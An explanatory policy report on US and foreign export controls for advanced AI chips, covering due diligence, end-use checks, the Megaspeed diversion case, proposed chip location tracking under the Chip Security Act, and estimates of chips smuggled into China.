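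Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed have made sellers' motives a political issue. Lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled a diversion investigation involving Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), and House Democrats have requested records. Those requests don't show that Nvidia knew of any diversion.

### Are the demands too vague and too expensive?

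Companies have reason to complain that they can't tell when they have done enough. BIS calls its list of red flags "non-exhaustive", so a seller who checks all 11 could still miss one that an investigator later considers obvious. The phrase "robust due diligence" doesn't specify how many layers of ownership to trace or when a site visit is necessary. Hughes Hubbard suggests reading BIS's phrase "for or on behalf of" Chinese companies as "directly or indirectly", so a seller would have to consider customers several steps away.

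A seller that carefully checks only the large data centres singled out in BIS's 2025 guidance would overlook many that the November 2026 rule covers. In the guidance, BIS asks for extra scrutiny of data centres that can run 10 megawatts of advanced servers, or about 8,000 H100s on the assumptions above. The newer rule can require a licence for less than a tenth as many if Chinese companies use them.

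The best argument for keeping the rules somewhat vague is that buyers adapt to fixed tests, as chip designers did when they built products just below BIS's performance limits. If BIS promised that any company with a website and two years of accounts was safe, people would soon be selling companies that had both. BIS has set firmer tests when it could find facts that are hard to fake. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave foundries specific procedures after the public asked for them. But sellers have no measure of a customer's honesty equivalent to a foundry's transistor count.

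Whether these checks are too expensive depends heavily on the size of the sale. If an ownership report and a site visit cost $50,000, they add 0.01 per cent to the price of the 2,000 servers, so cost is a poor reason to skip them. The same checks would add 10 per cent to an order for two servers. BIS allows for this to some extent by presenting its suggested customer forms as optional additions to what a company already does. But a small seller that skips the site visit can't be sure BIS will be as lenient if the two servers later turn up at a missile institute.

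## Can anyone check where the machines are after delivery?

Most of a seller's checks end when the servers arrive. The buyer can then move, lend or rent out the machines, and the seller may not hear from the buyer until something breaks. US officials can visit some of the machines, and Congress is close to requiring new ways of tracing exported chips.

### How an end-use check works

An end-use check is an inspection of exported goods to confirm that the recipient complies with the EAR. BIS posts export control officers at several US embassies and consulates, and sends agents for particular cases. Both visit the site, look for the goods and ask staff how they use them.

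These officers have no police powers abroad, so they need the host government's agreement, and some governments delay. Axelrod (2023), who then led export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that if a host government doesn't allow a check within 60 days of a request, BIS may put the unchecked company on the Unverified List, which makes it harder for the company to buy American goods. If another 60 days pass without a check, the company can be added to the Entity List.

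Under this policy, a company can lose its American suppliers because its government did nothing. That is hard on an honest company, though it gives businesses a reason to press their government to set a date. The policy also does little to preserve surprise, because a dishonest company that hears about a request on the first day could have two months to bring servers back or prepare an explanation.

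In a speech on enforcement, a BIS official said the Bureau lacked the resources to monitor every export, and that choosing one investigation meant leaving out others. Kurland (2024), another BIS official, told the Senate that the Bureau directs its checks at the Chinese, Russian and Iranian parties that concern it most. This makes each check more likely to find a violation. But because BIS doesn't choose the companies at random, the results can't show how common diversion is among ordinary buyers.

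### What an inspector can establish

An inspector can test whether chips are missing without counting all of them. Suppose a data centre bought 10,000 GPUs and secretly sent 500 elsewhere. An inspector with the manufacturer's sales records could pick 60 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. The chance that all 60 are still there is 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 5 percent. If only 100 chips had gone, an inspector checking 60 would have a 55 percent chance of finding none missing, and would need to check about 300 for a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion.

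The method depends on getting the serial numbers from someone other than the data centre's operator. An operator that supplies its own list can leave out the missing chips, so that every number on the list matches a chip on site. Independent records are harder to collect when the chips passed through a server maker and several distributors.

Finding all the chips doesn't identify their users. Customers of a Malaysian data centre work over the network, so its servers look the same to an inspector whether the customer is in Tokyo or Shanghai. To identify the users, the inspector has to read contracts, payments and login records, then trace the companies named in them.

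*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and rates how ready each one is. Cloud providers already keep much of the information needed for monitoring. They also record power and network use for billing and fraud detection. However, each provider has only its own records, and a customer can divide its work among several providers.

The same data can give a clue to what a customer is doing. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. Researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. Even if it worked on them, it would show only that somebody was training a model, not whether the model was for a civilian or military user.

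### Finding sites that nobody has declared

Inspectors also need to know where the machines are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well governments could find hidden computing power if they agreed to limit AI development. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings.

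That is poorly suited to the November 2026 rule on rented computing power. Under the rule, about 760 H100s serving Chinese companies can be enough to require a licence. A data centre of that size needs around one megawatt and could fit in part of an ordinary office building.

Sales records and company documents reveal more than satellite images, but they usually identify the chips' owner rather than the building that houses them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI traced only about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the total, to specific facilities, though it looked only for large sites.

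Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips to a specific company, but it attributed 1.12 million of them to China as a whole. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Many private companies never announce what they buy, so an unknown owner is not evidence of smuggling. But hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no publicly known owner, so BIS could not simply work through a list of addresses to check them.

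### The Megaspeed investigation

Since 2024, US officials have been investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore firm that provides Chinese companies with computing power. They have not said publicly whether all the firm's chips are where they should be.

Trade records cited in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) show that, from June 2024 to February 2026, the firm's purchases of Nvidia-based equipment came to at least $4.8 billion. That would buy about 110,000 GPUs at the price Indosat paid for its servers in Indonesia, or about 154,000 at $250,000 for a server with eight H100s. No one could account for that many chips by visiting one office or data centre.

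The main dates come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) and from Singapore's own account, which Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) summarises:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation after its monitoring for chip diversion finds suspicious activity. |
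| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs begin investigating Megaspeed and several other companies over suspected false declarations about server purchases. |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers carry out an end-use check and interview Alice Huang, Megaspeed's chief executive. |
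| After the check | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation. |
| February 2026 | Singapore's police conclude that they have insufficient evidence that Alice Huang committed an offence. |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce files a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. |

The two US departments did not report what the inspectors saw in June 2025 or whether the serial numbers matched Nvidia's records. Singapore's investigation concerned servers that had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether somebody had then sent them elsewhere. On their visit to Singapore, the inspectors could examine paperwork and question executives, but they would have needed Malaysia's cooperation to look at those servers.

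The trade records also continue for eight months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. These later records may include earlier orders that arrived late, or equipment that other companies supplied. Nvidia's list was a private decision that did not legally bind other sellers, who often needed no licence to export to Singapore before November 2026.

### The dispute over how officials handled the case

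According to YAC News, Commerce investigators were told in 2025 to clear all contact with Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, the political appointee who runs BIS. The instruction came some weeks after Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, called Kessler. A separate order barred the investigators from naming Megaspeed in communications outside the department. In August 2025, Teter emailed the agents on the case to say that Kessler had allowed Nvidia to contact them.

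The department has not identified who gave the instruction or said whether it slowed the investigation. A Commerce official said Kessler wanted the agents to follow normal procedure and never ordered them to pass information to the company. BIS denied any irregularity in its enforcement. Nvidia said Teter had called to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments.

The order of these events does not show that Teter's call led to the instruction. A department might reasonably want one senior official to coordinate its contacts with a company as large as Nvidia. But an investigator who must get permission before each question to Nvidia, the main supplier, will probably work more slowly, and Nvidia's records could show which chips are missing.

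Commerce later paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Such a pause can protect a criminal case, since witnesses may give conflicting accounts to two sets of investigators, but it can also delay the administrative measures that only Commerce can take.

Almost a year and a half passed between the June 2025 check and the Entity List filing. Secrecy can't fully explain the delay, because Megaspeed had known about the investigation since at least the day of the check. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on the company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

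Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November over a relationship with Alice Huang. The two US departments did not allege that the relationship had affected Nvidia's sales to her company, which would have been a conflict of interest. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, hours before Commerce posted the Entity List decision, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

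### What the authorities have and haven't found

AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that US authorities allege Megaspeed diverted advanced chips to China. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes BIS as citing only a "significant risk" that the seven companies are or will become involved in diversion. BIS did not say that diversion had happened, and it doesn't legally have to prove that to list a company.

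The seven companies now need a licence for anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. This cuts off new American chips and most American spare parts, but it does not recover chips already delivered or show where they are.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that the company had hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. A full inventory could settle much of the dispute if outsiders can compare it with the sales records of Nvidia and the server makers. If the law firm reports only to Megaspeed, the public will have to rely on what the company releases.

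Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report that Apex Enterprise Solutions, another of the listed companies, is an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted chips covered by US restrictions, and that it would use all legal avenues to protect its rights.

Unlike American investigators, Singapore's police are examining whether anyone lied about server purchases, which could be an offence in Singapore even if the servers never went to China. The police found that Alice Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed. They warned her, and Singapore has barred her from returning. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reported that investigations into Megaspeed and six other people were continuing.

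By late November, no US criminal charges against Megaspeed had been reported. The Justice Department said it had charged 17 defendants in six other chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. In the Megaspeed case, the department has not said which chips, if any, reached a barred user.

### How signal delay can locate a chip

Investigators would have a better starting point if each chip could give reliable evidence of its location. Satellite positioning is poorly suited to this because its signals are weak indoors and can be faked. Several proposals instead use the time a message takes to travel between the chip and a trusted server.

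The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key the manufacturer installed and sends back the result. The signature shows that the reply came from that particular chip, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance. The server measures how long the exchange took.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). The message has to go there and back, so the greatest possible distance is:

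distance in kilometres = 300 × time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a data centre in Singapore has declared that it holds a chip, and the trusted server is also in Singapore. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres away.

| Time for the reply | Greatest possible distance | What the server can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 4 milliseconds | 600 km | The chip isn't in China. |
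| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | The chip isn't in China. |
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km | The chip could be in Singapore, Shanghai or many other places. |

A reply can be slow even if the chip hasn't moved, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to produce its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance. The server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, since a delay can make a chip look farther away but not closer.

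The test is less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule out a site across the border. A network therefore needs servers close to where companies keep their chips. Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that several dozen would be enough, and that setting up and running the system would cost under $1 million over several years.

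Forwarding the messages from Singapore to a chip in Shanghai would not make the chip appear to be in Singapore, because the journey would add at least 25 milliseconds. A better-equipped opponent might try to extract the chip's secret key and answer from somewhere else, or interfere with the chip's software or the trusted server. Extracting the key requires physical access and considerable skill for each chip, so governments would pose a greater threat than ordinary smugglers.

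The owner can also disconnect the chip. A chip that doesn't reply might be in a smuggler's warehouse, but it might also be broken, in storage or on a network that a bank keeps off the internet. Officials would have to decide how long a chip can go without replying before they send an inspector. Still, if a thousand chips from one shipment stopped replying in the same week, BIS would have a much better lead than most of those it has now.

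Indosat's servers would have passed any location check because they were in Indonesia, as declared, but the customer that planned to use them was in Shanghai. A location check also can't detect a sale to another company in the same city.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters keep track of advanced chips after delivery. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip exported, reexported or transferred abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable, using methods that are already feasible.

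The bill largely lets Commerce choose how to check locations. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, written statements from companies and location signals from the chips as options. If Commerce accepted a written statement, the law would add little to the end-user statements that buyers already sign. Location signals would give officials evidence that doesn't depend on the buyer's honesty.

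Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the bill describes inspections as "periodic" but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced. An operator that knows the date could move or return equipment before the visit. The bill's wording supports this objection, although Commerce could still require surprise visits when it writes the detailed rules.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could implement chip tracking, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster said they had never put this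 in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

Nvidia already has software for managing groups of GPUs, called Fleet Intelligence. Such software could help an honest operator show that its chips are in place, but it would be much less effective against smugglers if they could choose not to install it.

The bill is now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include it along with two other bills on chip exports. One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months.

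On 8 December, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the defense bill text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the text includes all three bills and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. They are not yet law. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline and the president signs it in December 2026, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

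### Which mechanisms are ready?

Ansari rates each mechanism by the most advanced version that researchers or companies have described publicly. "Currently deployable" means working systems or prototypes exist. "Near-term" means the mechanism still needs engineering work but not new basic research.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Currently deployable | Visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. |
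| Cloud providers' usage records | Currently deployable | Each provider sees only its own customers. |
| Measuring a site's power use | Currently deployable for rough detection | It can't distinguish AI training from, for example, climate simulation. |
| A registry of chips and their owners | Near-term | Somebody has to report each transfer truthfully. |
| Location checks by signal delay | Near-term | Strong protection against tampering needs more research. |
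| Counting a chip's calculations | Requires research and development | No working prototype exists. |
| Disabling a chip remotely | Requires research and development | Many governments would reject it. |

The methods that are ready mostly help officials find and count machines, while those that could limit or stop a particular use need more development. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its calculations and memory use, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and whoever controls the chip's basic software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop a secure version, and that it would take another four years to become widespread.

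The main obstacles to building an off-switch into chips are securing it against an owner who can open the chip, and then replacing the millions of chips that lack one. One design would scatter 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, each of which would stop part of the chip from working unless it regularly received a fresh digital licence. At about 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would use about 400 million transistors, only 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion.

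Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about tracking new chips. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, package them or supply their memory, so governments could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. They expect such a system to keep working even if dangerous uses come to need fewer chips, but they expect hidden chips to become harder to find. Their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and political obstacles, which have slowed the Chip Security Act.

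### Objections on security, privacy and sales

Any chip feature that sends information out or accepts outside commands could give attackers a way in. Some caution is reasonable because researchers have repeatedly found ways to break the protected areas, called SGX, that Intel built into its processors to keep data safe even from a computer's owner.

The risk of hacking is a stronger objection to remote off-switches than to location checks. A hacker who took over an off-switch could shut down computers at a hospital or bank as well as smuggled ones. A location check only requires the chip to sign a random number, so a flaw in it might reveal where the chip is or let somebody fake an answer, but would not by itself stop the chip from working.

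Off-switches also raise a political problem that better engineering can't solve. A government that buys American chips for its public services would have to trust that the US government would never switch them off in a trade dispute. Researchers have suggested requiring several countries to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked this out in detail.

A smaller concern with location checks is privacy, since some companies and governments keep the addresses of their data centres secret. The test can be made imprecise, because BIS mainly needs to know that a chip isn't in a restricted country. A reply within 10 milliseconds can establish that without revealing the city. But replies to several servers would narrow down the location, so the rules would have to limit what the servers' operators record and who can see it.

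The effect on sales is harder to predict. Some foreign customers may prefer chips that don't report to an American system, especially if Chinese alternatives improve. Others might accept a location check in return for fewer licence applications and visits, but the quoted parts of the bill contain no such provision.

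## How do other governments control these transfers?

Most governments that control computer exports start from a list agreed by an international group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, and add national rules for goods not on it. The group has not adopted the US thresholds for AI chips, so a server that needs a US licence may not need one from the country it is leaving.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, agree on which weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) they should control. The arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 members, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, Russia and every EU country except Cyprus. China and Taiwan are not members, nor are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the five countries for which the United States added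 a licence requirement in November 2026.

The group does not issue licences. Each member writes the list into its own law and decides which exports to allow. Members have also committed to share information about their exports of dual-use goods to non-members, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

The Wassenaar list's main test for computers is adjusted peak performance, an older measure based on 64-bit arithmetic. Members agreed on the formula in December 2005. The current American limit of 70 weighted teraflops follows the list, while an earlier European version had a limit of 29. The list has no equivalent of TPP, the American score for AI chips. As a result, a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300s, which is far better for AI than one with eight H100s, falls well below the limit, while the H100 server exceeds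 it.

Members change the list by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Few governments would let others outvote them on what their own companies can sell, but the consensus rule also gives Russia a veto over controls that would be used partly against it. The group's founding document also rules out targeting any particular state, which is hard to reconcile with American rules that depend on whether a buyer's parent company is Chinese. The changes the chair announced in December 2025 concern goods such as lasers, cameras and parachutes, not chips or computers. Members were due to meet again in December 2026.

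Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* reports that the European Union's November 2025 update was the first to include goods that no multilateral group had agreed to control. The new entry for computers covers quantum computers, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission revises dual-use list* (2025), and Britain scheduled a similar update for 16 December 2025. The EU could restrict AI chips the same way, but it would then have to license sales that it now leaves to the US government.

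### Catch-all controls in Europe

The EU and the United Kingdom also require licences for some goods that aren't on their lists, under rules called catch-all controls. Under the EU's 2021 export control regulation, an exporter needs a licence if the authorities notify it that its goods may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or for missiles that can carry them. The same applies to military uses in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows of such a use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether it needs a licence. In the American system, the exporter's knowledge alone can create the licence requirement.

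Suppose a company in Munich sells 100 servers, each with eight B300s, to a Chinese university laboratory that studies metals for both car makers and a missile institute. If the company delivers them as one supercomputer, the machine is probably on the European list, because its combined speed is about 310 weighted teraflops even with the lower of the formula's two weightings. If it sells them as separate servers, each is well below the limit and only the catch-all control can apply.

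The company would have to report the sale if it knew about nuclear-capable missile work. If it knew only about the crash research and German officials had no suspicions, it would need no European licence, but it would still need an American one because the chips remain subject to the EAR in Germany.

It is less clear whether the military part of the EU's catch-all control covers ordinary military use in China. The 2021 regulation refers to embargoes adopted through formal decisions, but European leaders announced the 1989 arms embargo on China in a political declaration, so member states can disagree about whether the control applies. Britain settled the question for its own exporters in 2022 by adding China to the countries covered by its military end-use control. The EU regulation still applies in Northern Ireland, as the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) notes,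 so exporters in Belfast and Birmingham could face different rules for the same server.

A contract to design a supercomputer can also fall under these rules. Drawings and specifications count as technology, even when sent by email. The EU separately controls "technical assistance", which includes advice, training and consulting. A provider needs a licence if the authorities notify it that its help concerns a listed item intended for one of the catch-all uses, and it must report any such use that it knows about. Member states can extend these requirements to unlisted items. A German engineer who designs the cooling for a cluster of Chinese processors may be outside American law, but could still need permission from the German government if the cluster will simulate nuclear-capable missiles.

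The EU has gone further than the United States in one respect, by controlling the rental of computing power rather than the supply of chips to data centres. Its October 2025 sanctions barred European companies from providing high-performance computing services, including access to GPUs, to the Russian government and organisations established in Russia. But the ban doesn't cover Chinese customers, and the catch-all controls apply to goods and assistance, not computing time.

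### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan also combines a control list with catch-all controls, and has updated both, according to *Update on Japan’s Export Controls* (2025), a presentation by its trade ministry, METI. The changes to its list from February 2026 include revised specifications for integrated circuits, according to Thomson Reuters' *JP updates export control regulations*. South Korea, which chairs the Wassenaar plenary for 2026, combines the two in a similar way.

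Taiwan isn't a Wassenaar member, but it applies its own list of strategic goods, modelled on the international ones. South Korean companies make much of the memory in AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the processors, so both governments could restrict supply at the source. But American rules on foreign-made products already cover most of these chips, so Taiwan's and South Korea's own controls matter most for goods that contain little American technology.

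### Malaysia's permits and Singapore's investigations

Malaysia announced in July 2025 that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips would need a permit. In *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), the trade ministry (MITI) presented this as a way to close gaps while Malaysia considered adding the chips to its main control list.

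The legal text appears narrower than the announcement. The ministry used an existing catch-all provision, which requires exporters to give 30 days' notice if they know or have reason to suspect that goods will support weapons of mass destruction. On a plain reading, an exporter with no such suspicion doesn't have to notify anyone, according to *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), by the law firm Rahmat Lim. On that reading, a trader could send H200s from Johor to a chatbot company in Shanghai without a Malaysian permit, but would still need an American licence. The firm thought the ministry might still demand notice for every shipment. The text is also broader than the announcement in one way, since it covers powerful chips from any country.

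A company that deliberately breaks the rule faces a fine of up to RM20 million, or about $5 million. That is less than the price of two of the server racks that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, bought for a Chinese customer. Individuals face a harsher penalty of up to ten years in prison.

The permit also does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia and serve customers in China. On 12 November 2026, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said he could not see what law would allow an investigation of Megaspeed's Malaysian unit if it had bought GPUs for its own data centres. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that the government was considering a law that would require companies planning data centres to disclose who would operate them, where they would be and how many GPUs they would contain. These disclosures would help inspectors,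 since outside researchers can trace only a small share of the world's AI chips to specific buildings.

Johari's position shifted within a week. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that by 18 November Malaysia was investigating the Megaspeed unit and Johari was telling data centres to follow the new American rule. He said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips illegally, and wanted names and shipping manifests before acting. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government had asked Washington how the rule applied to licensing and services to third parties, and planned to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once it had official details.

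After the United States added Megaspeed and six other firms to its Entity List, Malaysia told data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. This goes further than the American listing, which restricts supplying the firms with goods and technology but doesn't generally forbid renting them space.

Malaysia has a lot of money at stake. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026. US investors contributed about RM60 billion to the country's total, and Chinese investors about RM38 billion. Even before the American rule appeared, banking executives said about half of the financing deals for upcoming data centres had stalled, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

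Singapore has relied on laws against deception, as in its police inquiry into possible false declarations over server purchases. The inquiry includes Megaspeed. In a press statement on 16 November, a government spokesperson wrote that the country did not condone companies using their Singapore links to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

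To prove such a case, Singapore may need records from American suppliers. According to Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests, particularly in a case involving the American server maker Super Micro. US investigators need Singapore's consent to inspect companies there, so each government can delay the other's investigations.

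### China's objections and its own controls

China's foreign ministry called the November rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (the use of one country's laws to govern conduct in another). It also accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between China and other countries (蔺, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Neither ministry named a specific measure.

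The threats came days before President Xi was due to meet President Trump at a summit in Shenzhen, and as a deadline for a minerals deal approached, according to *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026). China also has export controls on 16 American organisations ready to use. These are suspended, but are due to return on 10 January 2027 unless China extends the suspension again.

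China has weakened its legal objection by claiming similar powers itself. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain products made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the products' value. China suspended the measure the following month as part of a trade truce. Like the American foreign direct product rule, the measure would have applied to trade between two other countries because of where an input came from.

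China also limits what its own companies can buy. The H200s reportedly held up in Hong Kong are an example. These import limits let Beijing decide how quickly its companies move to domestic chips. The American rule takes away some of that choice, which gives Beijing a reason to protest against it even while keeping the same chips out.

### Joint controls or American reach?

The systems differ most in how they treat AI chips and rented computing power:

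| | Item | Destination | User | Use | Remote access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI chips by TPP, and computers that contain them | Selected countries, including China | Entity List and other lists; companies with Chinese parents | Weapons, military uses, supercomputers in China | Licence to supply chips to some data centres with Chinese customers |
| European Union | Computers by 64-bit speed; quantum computers | Anywhere outside the EU, with simpler licences for close allies | Sanctions lists | Weapons of mass destruction; military uses in embargoed countries | Ban on services to Russia |
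| United Kingdom | Similar to the EU | Anywhere abroad, with simpler licences for close allies | Sanctions lists | Similar to the EU, with China named for military uses | No general licence requirement |
| Malaysia | AI chips, under a catch-all provision | Anywhere abroad | Anyone involved in weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction | Instruction not to serve seven named firms |

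Because other countries' rules leave these gaps, the United States extends its own law abroad. American controls apply to a chip for as long as it exists, according to *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, so a foreign data centre that only houses a tenant's servers could be liable. The firm advises landlords to make tenants promise to obey American law and to reserve the right to end the lease if they don't, so a Malaysian landlord could evict a tenant that had broken no Malaysian law.

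America's allies have objected to this kind of control over foreign companies too. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, including equipment made in Europe with American technology. The European Community protested that this violated international law, and President Reagan lifted the measures within months. The November 2026 rule gives allies a commercial reason to object as well, because it exempts American-owned data centres and so puts local competitors at a disadvantage.

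The practical case for applying US controls abroad is still strong. The United States could write the November rule without the consent of Russia, which can block decisions in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the rule covers rentals that Malaysian law didn't cover. Waiting for the Arrangement to agree on a similar rule would probably mean having no control at all.

American officials depend on local authorities to search a building in Johor or demand customs records in Singapore, and those authorities are more likely to do so for a rule that their own government helped write. Shared rules would also make it harder for a customer refused in Malaysia to rent computing power in a country with weaker checks. An agreement among the few countries that make advanced chips and the main ones that host them would avoid the Russian veto. However, the host countries would be giving up Chinese business,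 so they would want something in return.

Faster licences are one possible incentive. The American programme for approving data centres in advance, which the November rule reportedly abolished, offered easier shipments in return for assurances from the host government. Malaysia could offer its proposed register of data centres in a similar bargain. Singapore is already asking for "trusted access" to chips for legitimate businesses.

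## How much restricted computing still gets through, and what do the controls achieve?

Every published figure for the number of restricted chips smuggled into China is an estimate from partial evidence. Central estimates range from about 140,000 in 2024 alone to well over a million by late 2026. Chinese companies probably get more computing power by renting chips abroad than from smuggled chips, and renting has mostly been legal.

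Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100 equivalents, dividing each chip's 8-bit speed by that of an H100. A B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5 H100s, and an H20 counts as about 0.15.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). CNAS multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each might sell. Vendors are fairly easy to find, because Chinese law doesn't prohibit selling these chips. Sales per vendor are much less certain, and the estimates CNAS used ranged from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

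Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines that approach with a second one. The researchers added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. They reduced this total to allow for false allegations and failed shipments, then raised it for undetected smuggling.

The result depends heavily on what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Each known chip could therefore represent anywhere from 1.25 to 10 smuggled chips. This method gave a median of about 530,000 H100 equivalents, and the vendor method gave 700,000. Blending the two gave 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't fully independent because some cases appear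 in both.

Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for diversion, is one of the largest cases and one of the most doubtful. It accounts for about 111,000 of the H100 equivalents in the known allegations. In late 2025, Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips that the firm had reportedly imported. However, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) notes that Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Without Megaspeed, the known allegations fall to about 171,000 H100 equivalents, though Epoch AI's model did allow for the possibility that none of the firm's chips had gone to China.

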